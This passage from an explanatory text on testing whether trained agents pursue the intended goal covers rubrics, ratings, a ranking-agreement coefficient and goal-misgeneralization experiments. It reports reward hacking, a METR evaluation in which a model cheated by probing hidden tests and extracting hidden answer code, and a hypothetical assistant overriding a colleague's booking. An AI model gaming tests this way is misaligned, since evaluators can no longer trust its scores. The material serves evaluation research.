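The same numbers would be wrong for the delivery robot. Suppose the careful run takes six moves, and the intrusive and abandoned runs take four each. With 50 points for a delivery, −1 per move and −10 for disturbing a meeting, the careful run scores 44, the intrusive run 36 and the abandoned run −4. But the user prefers the abandoned run to the intrusive one, so the penalty for disturbing a meeting would have to be more than 50 points.

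A similar problem affects one of the environments in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). An item on the way to the goal gives the agent 5 extra points but makes 90% of its later actions random. The hidden score only removes the 5 points, so an agent that picks up the item and still happens to reach the goal in the same number of steps gets the same hidden score as if the item had been harmless.

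This kind of criterion works well when the simulator records everything that matters and the user can say roughly how bad each violation is. The same 2026 paper also applies it outside grids, building text versions of the hazards into office-like tasks such as a database migration and a compliance review. However, each environment needs its own function, and Leike and colleagues warn that theirs may not work for other instances of the same problem.

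### Rubrics of subtasks

The items on a rubric can be the stages of a task. Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent uses such a rubric to improve rewards during training. A vision-language model, GPT-5, splits the written instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on each candidate and records some runs. GPT-5 reviews images and per-step reward values from the runs, then scores each subtask 0 for failure, 0.5 for partial success or 1 for success. The next round builds on the candidate with the highest average score, after GPT-5 revises the subtasks and reward code to correct what went wrong.

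The item scores are useful because they show where a run failed. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up a charger and plug it into a socket. An early policy scored 1 each for reaching, grasping and lifting the charger, 0.5 for lining it up with the socket and 0 for inserting it. The arm hovered in front of the socket because the reward there was already high and pushing further earned little more. A yes/no verdict would only have shown that the charger wasn't plugged in.

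Those scores average 0.70, which is high given that the charger isn't plugged in. In an early run of the package task, GPT-5 scored the seven subtasks 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 0.64. In that run, the humanoid crouched, leaned its upper body on the package and never got it close enough to the target to register a success.

An average lets good marks on easy items make up for failure on the one item the user cares about. If the delivery robot's rubric awards one point each for the right person, an intact parcel, an undisturbed meeting and closed fire doors, the intrusive and abandoned runs both get three out of four. The evaluator can fix this by making some items compulsory, so that failing one fails the whole run, and by reporting each item's score next to the average.

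Rubrics work well for long tasks with recognisable stages. For a final test, the evaluator has to stop editing the rubric. The Reward Design Agent may reword a subtask after each round, which helps it write better rewards but means scores from different rounds aren't strictly comparable.

### Ratings, and a package that arrived the wrong way

Some instructions are hard to turn into a list of criteria. The humanoid was supposed to push the package smoothly, and a viewer can usually recognise smooth pushing more easily than specify the forces and speeds it requires. In such cases an evaluator can ask for one overall rating of how well the run followed the instruction.

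Lee and colleagues used ratings for their final evaluation and called the result the alignment rate. For each task, they trained a policy with each of three random seeds, recorded five videos of each policy, and gave each video to GPT-4.1 with the instruction. GPT-4.1 rated every video four times on a scale from 1 ("completely incorrect") to 5 ("fully correct"). The 60 ratings per task therefore came from only 15 videos, and rating the same video four times reduces noise from the judge but adds no information about the policy.

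The success rate came from the yes/no checks built into each benchmark. The main comparison was with Eureka, an earlier system that also has a language model write and revise reward code. Eureka revises the code using only statistics about the reward, without visual observations of the robot.

| Tasks | Source of the reward | Alignment rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm | Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
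| | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | Hand-written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| | Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| | Hand-written by people | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The two measures gave similar results on the tabletop tasks, where the instructions mostly described an end state. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka had a slightly higher success rate, but the Reward Design Agent did much better on alignment.

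The package task shows how much the measures can differ for a single agent. In an early round, the Reward Design Agent's policy delivered the package every time, but its alignment rate was only 0.30 because the humanoid was pushing with its torso. GPT-5 detected the weak hand contact and changed the reward function so that it rewarded moving the package forward only if both hands were on it. The success rate was already at its maximum, but the alignment rate rose to 0.68 over the following rounds. Eureka's policy for this task had an alignment rate of 0.28.

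Lee and colleagues don't describe the scale for those figures consistently. They say they divided the average rating by 5 to put it between 0 and 1. The lowest possible rating is 1, so the lowest possible result is 0.20, yet they report an alignment rate of 0.08 for the hand-written reward on the package task.

They may have subtracted 1 and divided by 4, which does give a range from 0 to 1. The 0.30 would then correspond to an average rating of 2.2 and the 0.68 to about 3.7. If they divided by 5, the averages were 1.5 and 3.4. An average of 1.5 would mean that at least half the ratings were 1, the grade for failing to achieve the goal, even though every run passed the success check. That makes the first explanation more plausible. The 0.08 may also be a misplaced number, since it matches the average success rate of the hand-written rewards on the humanoid tasks. The same method comes first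 in each case, but a reader can't convert the alignment rates back into ratings with confidence.

On either scale, 0.68 is below the grade for "mostly correct", so even the improved policy didn't reliably do what the instruction described. The comparison is also a little unfair to the hand-written rewards. HumanoidBench had no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own, and the benchmark's reward designers had never been asked to make the robot use both hands.

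Finally, the experiment compared criteria and did not test held-out behaviour. In the package environment, the package always started in the same place and the target moved by up to half a metre in each direction, in both training and evaluation. A robot that had learned to push the package properly from that spot might do something else if the package started on the other side.

A rating is a good choice when the manner of doing something matters and is hard to specify. Its main drawback is that it combines different faults into one number. On this scale, a robot must achieve the goal to get a 4 or higher, so one that pushes the package gently but stops just short might get a 3, and so might one that kicks it onto the target. Rating the result and the manner separately would distinguish these cases. If the judge is a model, its ratings also need to be validated against people's ratings.

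### Rankings and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A user who can't say how many points to deduct for a disturbed meeting may still know which of two runs they prefer. A ranking records these preferences, but it doesn't show whether the best run was good enough, since the user could rank six runs that were all unacceptable. Rankings are therefore most useful for comparing two agents, or for checking whether a numerical criterion matches the user's preferences before anyone relies on it.

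The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced by Muslimani and colleagues for checking rewards, measures that agreement. It takes pairs of trajectories that the user has compared and looks at which one gets the higher number. With ties included, the formula is

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here *P* is the number of pairs that the user and the numerical criterion put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X*₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the criterion, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only in the user's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

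Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a self-driving car. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0 and a crash has a return of −50. The fourth option is a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$$

The order by return is therefore safe drive, risky policy, parked car, crash. Most people would rather leave the car parked than accept a one in ten chance of a crash. Four options make six pairs, and the user's ranking matches the order by return on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

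Changing the return for a crash to −100 lowers the value of the risky policy to 9 − 10 = −1. The risky policy then ranks below staying parked, so all six pairs agree and the coefficient is 1. If the return for a crash were exactly −90, the risky policy and staying parked would tie at 0, and the coefficient would be 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

A coefficient of 1 means only that the criterion agrees with the user on the options they ranked. With a crash return of −100, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked whenever the risk of a crash is below one in eleven. A policy that crashes 5% of the time has an expected return of 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. The user would probably reject that policy too, but it wasn't among the options they ranked.

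An evaluator can apply the same formula to a rubric. The user ranks the delivery robot's careful run first, the abandoned run second and the intrusive run third. On the four-point rubric, these runs score 4, 3 and 3. Two pairs of runs are in the same order in the ranking and the rubric scores, and the third pair is tied on the rubric, so the coefficient is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. If the item about meetings is worth two points, the scores become 5, 4 and 3, and the coefficient rises to 1.

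The choice of trajectories matters more than the arithmetic. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent meant to water tomatoes in a gridworld. Its reward model was trained on 1,800 comparisons between trajectories. In many of those pairs, the preferred trajectory visited more cells with tomatoes, so the model learned to reward every visit, which could have agreed perfectly with comparisons like these. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, when the agent waters it. The trained agent stayed at a single tomato and left the others dry. Exposing the error would have required comparing a run that repeatedly visits one tomato with a run that waters several.

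Muslimani and colleagues recommend sampling trajectories with qualitatively different behaviour, and used partly trained agents to produce theirs. They also tested how many trajectories a person needs to rank, using 54 reward functions in a small grid where an agent looks for food and water. The coefficients from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200, and using 25 trajectories raised the correlation to 0.93. Twelve may be enough to detect a badly wrong criterion, but 25 is safer for choosing between similar ones, and a more complicated task might need more.

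### Does the coefficient help people?

In the same food-and-water grid, Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning 12 ranked trajectories and asked them to pick the reward function from each pair that best matched the ranking. Participants chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. They rated their mental workload at 3.19 out of 7 without the coefficient and 1.96 with it.

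The choices were easier than those figures suggest. In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger in a 200-step run, while agents trained on the better one averaged between about 30 and 52. The study therefore mostly tested whether people could avoid a useless reward. The task's own score stood in for an expert in producing the ranking, so participants never had to deal with an expert's mistakes. Participants took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and didn't include the time someone would need to produce the ranking.

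In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the more realistic task of setting the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had chosen the better run in each of 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. All of them could see the return that their current weights gave each run, and six also saw the coefficient.

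The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward. Agents from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group (p = 0.042). Participants with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload. They still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for participants without it.

The 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, about the largest possible for five scores with that average. So one participant's reward produced agents that landed on the pad nearly every time, while the other four participants' rewards almost never did. The result is encouraging, but it depends on very few people. If one more person in that group had found good weights, the average would have been close to 40%.

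Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models directly on a smoothed version of the coefficient. Testing an agent trained that way requires new rankings.

### Users who want different things

All of these criteria assume that the evaluator knows whose wishes count. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) asked 21 people what it meant for an agent to behave respectfully while picking apples in a grid. Four agents each owned an orchard, and the agent being judged could enter the others' orchards and pick up litter, which earned it nothing. Another nine people judged the decisions of self-driving cars. In both studies, participants' ideas of good behaviour varied widely, and a reward model built for each person matched that person's judgments significantly better than baseline systems did.

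Their procedure is also useful for writing a test criterion, because people often don't know exactly what they want until they see examples. The system collected more than 1,000 trajectories, grouped them by similarity and showed the user a typical one from each group. The user explained in a few sentences whether the agent was being respectful. A language model then guessed which features the user was relying on and suggested others, such as whether the agent had taken apples from a neighbour. The user could revise their earlier answers before judging the cases the system was least certain about. The suggestions may influence the answers, which an evaluator could check by asking some users to explain their criteria without any suggestions.

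Averaging the users' judgments can hide disagreement. Suppose the addressee is out, and six of nine colleagues want the robot to leave the parcel at the door, while three want it returned to the mail room. If everyone rates the behaviour they want at 5 and the other at 1, leaving the parcel averages 3.7 and returning it averages 2.3. A robot that always leaves the parcel would get the higher average but do the wrong thing for three people every time. Separate alignment rates for the two groups would show this, and might lead the developers to have the robot ask each person.

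Rankings can't always be combined either. Three colleagues might rank leaving the parcel at the door, giving it to a neighbour and returning it to the mail room as follows:

| Colleague | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Door | Neighbour | Mail room |
| Ben | Neighbour | Mail room | Door |
| Chloe | Mail room | Door | Neighbour |

Two out of three users prefer the door to the neighbour, two prefer the neighbour to the mail room, and two prefer the mail room to the door. No numerical score can reproduce these majority preferences because they form a cycle. A score that ranks the door first, the neighbour second and the mail room third agrees with the majority on two pairs and disagrees on one, for a coefficient of 0.33. The coefficient is low because the users disagree with each other, so adjusting the score won't raise it.

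Different users sometimes need different criteria. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents to drive either aggressively or timidly in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The timid drivers tried to overtake less often, had fewer collisions and finished in worse positions. Finishing position would be a poor measure of alignment for a user who had asked for a timid driver. The researchers reported collisions, trips off the track, overtaking attempts and final position separately, so each user can judge the driver by the measures that fit what they wanted.

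### Runs that reach the goal by forbidden means

An evaluator also has to decide in advance how to count a run that achieves the result by breaking the rules. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this question when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time.

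GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

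| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. To get the figure of over 270 hours, METR counted finding the answer as equivalent to working it out, and that figure is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

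Excluding the runs in which the model cheated also creates a problem, because cheating doesn't occur at random. Excluding these runs left METR without data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is extremely wide. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may not carry over to another test.

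METR was mainly measuring capability. The decision is simpler for an alignment rate, because a run that does something the user has forbidden doesn't follow the user's intention, whatever it achieves. Suppose the delivery robot makes ten runs. It delivers four parcels properly, delivers three by driving through meetings and fails to deliver the other three. Its success rate is 70% and its alignment rate is 40%. Leaving out the runs through meetings would give four out of seven, or 57%, which is neither rate. If the evaluator reports all three counts, readers can calculate the rate they need.

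## Building test environments that reveal which goal was learned

After choosing the criterion, the evaluator builds environments in which a delivery robot that follows the corner rule would fail to meet it.

### Three grades of novelty

The mildest change from training is a new level from the same generator. (A level is one layout, and a generator is a program that makes layouts at random.) When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they reserved roughly the first 100 million generated levels for training and tested on later ones. An agent that had only memorised layouts would fail such a test. But a robot that follows the corner rule will pass in every new building as long as the generator keeps putting the addressee in the north-east corner.

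If the addressee occasionally sits outside the corner, testing in new buildings can expose the corner rule, but it probably won't. Suppose this happens in 1% of buildings. A robot that always delivers to the corner is then correct 99% of the time, which looks excellent. An evaluator who draws 100 new buildings at random has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not seeing even one where the addressee sits elsewhere.

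A shifted distribution goes further by changing something that the generator kept constant, such as the size of the building or the lighting. This tests whether the agent's skills carry over, but it separates the goal from a proxy only if the change happens to affect how the two are paired. Shah and colleagues give an example with Gopher, a language model. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3, each with exactly two unknown variables. The model was supposed to ask for the unknown values and then give the answer. It handled one unknown and three, but with none it asked redundant questions like "What's 6?" before answering. All three conditions were new, but only the one with no unknowns separates "ask for what is missing" from "ask something, then answer". Gopher learned this behavior from its prompt, without reinforcement learning, but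 the same reasoning applies to a trained agent.

The third grade is the distinguishing environment. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it in terms of expected return. Let *R* be the true goal, *R̃* the proxy and *V*(π; θ) the expected return of policy π in level θ. A level is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

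In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that maximizes return on the proxy goal also maximizes return on the true goal. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that maximizes return on the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than a chosen margin.

The theory counts a level as distinguishing if at least one efficient way of pursuing the proxy misses the true goal, but a good test level makes every efficient way miss it. For example, a mouse in a maze might have the cheese as its true goal and the top-left corner as the proxy. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and only one crosses the cheese, the level counts as distinguishing, yet a corner-seeking mouse may still get the cheese.

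The idea also works for moral objectives. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a train that can continue on its track or switch to another. In the common situations, either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. Someone who minimises deaths and someone who refuses to steer a train into anybody act identically in all of them. The two would act differently if there were five people on the current track and one on the other.

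### From a list of features to a set of levels

The evaluator first lists everything that was true wherever the agent earned reward in the training levels. If the simulator stores positions, colours and distances, a script can do much of this. Langosco and colleagues found several kinds of proxy: a direction, a location, a visual feature that two objects can share, and an intermediate step towards the real goal. For the delivery robot, the list might include the facts that the addressee's room was always in the north-east corner, farthest from the mail room, and carpeted in blue.

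The next job is to build levels in which each feature comes apart from the objective, and preferably from the other features too. With the mail room in the south-west, the north-east corner is also the farthest room. Moving only the addressee would reveal that the robot ignores names, but not which of those two rules it follows. If the evaluator moves the mail room to the south-east and the addressee to the south-west, the three rules lead to three rooms. A robot that reads names goes south-west, one that prefers the old corner goes north-east, and one that seeks the farthest room goes north-west. (Planted shortcuts, such as an answer file within the agent's reach, use the same principle to test for rule-breaking.)

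It also helps to change one thing at a time. In one test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the maze's walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and placed the cheese in 122 different positions. The results show where the trained agent finds the cheese and where it doesn't, which is more informative than an average over unrelated mazes.

Every distinguishing level needs a control level that is just as new to the agent but in which the goal and the proxy agree. In the rearranged building, the control level puts the addressee in the north-east corner room. That room and the south-west room are both two moves from the new mail room. If the robot can't reach the north-east room either, its failure to reach the south-west room is weak evidence about its goal.

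Shah and colleagues tested one agent under two changes to its training conditions. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and did far worse than a random policy. It kept following even though its observations included the penalties it received.

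### How often would an agent succeed by accident?

An agent that ignores the goal will sometimes reach it anyway, and how often depends on what counts as reaching it. Suppose the evaluator places the addressee at random in one of the eight rooms other than the mail room. A robot that always sets its parcel down in the north-east corner succeeds one time in eight, or 12.5%. Now suppose the task is to touch a coin placed in the same way, and entering its room counts as touching it. The shortest route from the south-west to the north-east passes through three rooms and ends in a fourth, so the same robot succeeds in half of all runs.

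A success rate of 55% would then be close to worthless. If each run either pursues the coin competently or ignores it, with *q* the share that pursues it and *b* the accidental rate, the observed rate is

$$p = q + (1-q)\,b \quad\text{so}\quad q=\frac{p-b}{1-b}$$

With *p* = 0.55 and *b* = 0.5, *q* is 0.1. The model is crude, since real agents can be partly attracted to something, but it prevents the worst misreadings. When an environment is too complicated to work out *b* by counting rooms, the evaluator can estimate it by making the coin invisible, running the agent, and recording how often its path crosses the coin's position.

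### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues used this baseline in their first experiment. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the run. Throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it in a random accessible place. The agent generally ignored the coin and continued competently to the end of the level.

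They counted capability failures separately from goal misgeneralization. A capability failure meant that the agent died or got stuck and reached neither the coin nor the end, and they measured these failures in levels like the training ones. Goal misgeneralization meant that the agent missed the coin but reached the end, and they measured it with the coin moved. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end misgeneralized somewhat less often than the invisible-coin baseline predicted, so the coin apparently influenced them a little. In the repeat by Shah and colleagues, the agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes was nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests no influence at all. The two teams used different training algorithms and networks, which may explain the difference.

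The agent's behaviour fitted both "move right" and "head for the wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues built a level to separate these two proxies, with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time.

This experiment also shows that inspecting an agent's internals instead of running it can give the wrong idea of its goal. The training method used a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. Someone who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall or turn back to it.

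The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues got a similar benefit by training agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level. Those agents later found the coin wherever it was in the level.

The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three gridworlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. When the proxy goal was a corner of the maze, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, and the same was true of a task with keys and chests. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal.

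They also proved that including a small share of distinguishing levels in training may not help. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels is distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy gets the best possible return in all the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, then it could stop at the proxy-following policy. The theorem doesn't establish how likely that is.

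An evaluator should therefore find out how often each pattern broke during training. If the developers moved the coin in some training levels, a moved coin only tests the agent on new levels of a familiar kind. That test is still worth running, but the evaluator also needs levels that break some other pattern.

### Two mazes, and keys without chests

In the first maze experiment, the agent kept going to the upper right corner after the cheese had moved. In a follow-up, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese at random positions inside a region in that corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with a larger region performed better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But until the region was quite large, agents still relied on location, even though going to the exact corner no longer reliably got them the cheese. An agent can therefore learn a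 proxy that doesn't fit the training levels perfectly.

In the second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line at a random position, so location couldn't serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem) and occasionally got stuck in a corner. Sampling error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the preference for colour over shape is clear. Rewarding the agent for reaching yellow lines was consistent with either goal, so whether this preference is a mistake depends on what the user wanted. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. If an evaluator hasn't fixed the criterion beforehand, a test like this will show what the agent prefers but not whether it is aligned.

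In the third experiment, an agent moved through a maze with keys and chests. It picked up keys by walking over them, and each chest it opened used up one key and earned a reward. Keys earned no reward themselves and were useful only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and nearly always worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

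Changing the numbers of keys and chests can change how much reward is available, so scores from an experiment like this need to be compared with care. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 3 keys and 10 chests in their ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones, so that the agent could open at most three chests in either. A more general remedy is to report regret, the difference between the agent's return and the best return possible in that level.

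### A formal test for goal pursuit

Langosco and colleagues also wanted a definition that didn't depend on a researcher watching videos and deciding that the agent seemed to be after something. They compared two explanations of a trajectory τ. The first is that an agent was pursuing some goal *R*. The second is that it came from a "device" *d*, a fixed rule for responding to observations that nobody had optimised for a goal:

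$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Each sum is the probability of the trajectory averaged over candidate goals or candidate devices, weighted by each candidate's prior plausibility (η). A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and, on average over its trajectories, the sum over goals is larger than the sum over devices. The same quantities can be used to calculate the probability of each candidate goal given the trajectory.

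The experiment used a 20 × 20 grid in which reaching each accessible square was a separate candidate goal. The devices reacted only to the kind of cell directly in front of them. A smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | −log *p*, pursuing a goal | −log *p*, device | Probability of pursuing a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
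| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison identifies the wandering policy as the one without a goal. It can't distinguish the policy that goes to the old position from the one that finds the goal anywhere, because both clearly head for a destination, but the reward can. The researchers scripted these trajectories to imitate each kind of behaviour, so the table shows that the arithmetic works but doesn't show that the method would succeed on a trained network.

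The definition is hard to apply. The tester has to list the possible goals and decide how plausible each one is, which is easy when the goals are squares on a grid but very hard in a video game. One natural way to estimate the probability of a trajectory given a goal is to train an agent on that goal and observe its behaviour, but this isn't feasible for every candidate. If the list omits the agent's actual goal, the agent's behaviour may fit none of the candidates and look aimless. Langosco and colleagues add that the framework doesn't naturally fit systems of several agents.

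Their two necessary conditions, varied training environments and a proxy, are more useful for planning a test. Without the variety, an agent tends to memorise sequences of actions that fail in new levels. The proxy is necessary because an agent pursuing a goal unrelated to the reward couldn't have earned a high reward in training. So an evaluator should look hardest for wrong goals in agents whose skills transfer well.

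### Telling incompetence from a wrong goal

An agent may earn low reward on a distinguishing level because it lacks the skills to do better or because it is competently pursuing a proxy goal. To tell these apart, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured return on non-distinguishing levels, return on distinguishing levels, and the return agents would have earned on the distinguishing levels if the proxy had been the goal. When distinguishing levels were rare in training, the standard method produced agents with low true return on those levels but high return on non-distinguishing ones. On the distinguishing levels, the agents also earned high return under the proxy goal of reaching the corner, which indicates that they had learned to pursue the proxy and had not simply lost their skills.

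Here are some invented measurements for the delivery robot, from 40 runs in control buildings and 40 in buildings where the addressee is not in the north-east corner.

| Robot | Reaches addressee in control buildings | Reaches addressee in distinguishing buildings | Goes to north-east corner in distinguishing buildings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 36 | 1 | It finds the addressee |
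| B | 38 | 2 | 36 | It goes to the corner |
| C | 38 | 5 | 4 | It follows some other proxy, or struggles with these buildings in particular |
| D | 9 | 7 | 8 | It navigates badly in new buildings |
| E | 38 | 20 | 18 | Both rules influence it, or each applies in some buildings |

Without the fourth column, B and C would look alike. The evaluator needs to look more closely at C's trajectories. If the robot ended 30 of its runs in rooms with blue carpets, the evaluator has found another proxy. If it stopped at the first door each time, it probably lacks skill. E is realistic because a learned goal can lie between the intended goal and the proxy, as it did for the agent that collected too many shields in the monster grid.

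The evaluator also needs to know the highest score to expect from an agent. Some test mazes in the 2025 experiments had no solution, so even a perfect agent couldn't score 100%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the performance of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the ceiling.

To apply Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, the evaluator also has to tune a copy of robot B. If the copy reads the names on the doors after a few practice runs, B probably had the skill already. If the copy needs as much practice as a new robot, B's problem is capability.

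### New starting points

Sometimes an evaluator can reveal which goal an agent learned by starting it in an unusual state, without building a new environment. Shah and colleagues did this with an agent that kept learning while it chopped trees for reward. The trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left, so the best long-term policy was to spare them when they were scarce. At first the agent was too clumsy to run out of trees, so nothing distinguished chopping sustainably from chopping as fast as possible. The researchers took copies from different points in training and measured how strongly each was drawn to trees when a given number remained, on a scale where 0 was roughly a random policy and 1 a greedy one. Around the time when reward first peaked, the agent still went for trees when only one to three were left, and it went on to cut down every tree in most of its environments. A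 test that started with two trees would have revealed this tendency.

Reddy and colleagues used new starting points to test for a danger that ordinary training might never reveal. Their method generates trajectories, has the user label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and trains a reward model on the labels. An agent then uses that model to plan its actions in a test environment that has the same rules but may start the agent in different places. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the reward model correctly identified all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered one. The comparison methods did not learn about any of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

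The goals "reach the target" and "reach the target without entering the trap" lead to the same behaviour wherever the trap is out of the way, but a run that starts near the trap distinguishes them. The comparison with testing a frozen robot is limited because Reddy and colleagues carried a reward model over to the test environment and had an agent plan afresh from it, so their result is evidence about that model and the planner. The users who labelled the trajectories were also simulated.

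### Changing the user as well as the environment

For a language-model agent that talks to people, the user is part of the environment. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained agents with one simulated user and tested them with nine others in eight environments, three of which were new to the agents. Agents trained with a purpose-built user simulator, also called MIMESIS, averaged 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user. The MIMESIS-trained agents scored higher with all nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points.

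This is a good design, but the results are less specific than they could be. Phan and colleagues report only one average over all eight environments for each user, so readers can't tell how the agents did in the three new ones. The same trained agents presumably faced all nine users, so the nine comparisons aren't independent confirmations. A higher score in a new environment is evidence of skill, but nothing in the design distinguishes agents that learned the intended objective from agents that learned a particular proxy.

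The choice of simulated user can greatly change a test result. Phan and colleagues measured how often a fixed agent based on GPT-5.5 completed customer-service tasks. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when general-purpose models from three leading developers played the user. Those models are more helpful than typical customers. With simulators trained to imitate people, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with real people.

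A simulated user who is too helpful can also conceal a wrong goal. If the user states every requirement and accepts every refusal, an agent that does what the message says will act the same way as one that does what the user wants within the rules. Phan and colleagues identified 13 kinds of difficult behaviour in real conversations, and several would make good distinguishing conditions. The most common in their sample was judging an answer by a standard the user never stated. Another was continuing to ask for something after being told that policy forbids it. An evaluator could have a simulated user keep insisting on a courier this afternoon when every slot is full. An office assistant that has learned to please whoever is typing might then cancel a colleague's booking, while one that has learned the intended objective would refuse again. The control would be an equally insistent user on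 a day with free slots.

### Proxies nobody thought of

An evaluator can only separate the goal from proxies that are on the list. Shah and colleagues regard this as a core difficulty for training on more varied data, and it applies equally to testing. Many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, and nobody notices most of them. In their hypothetical example, an assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants after she starts to prefer video calls. Few testers in 2019 would have included a pandemic. Designers of image classifiers have missed proxies too, as with a system for recognising skin cancer that was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph.

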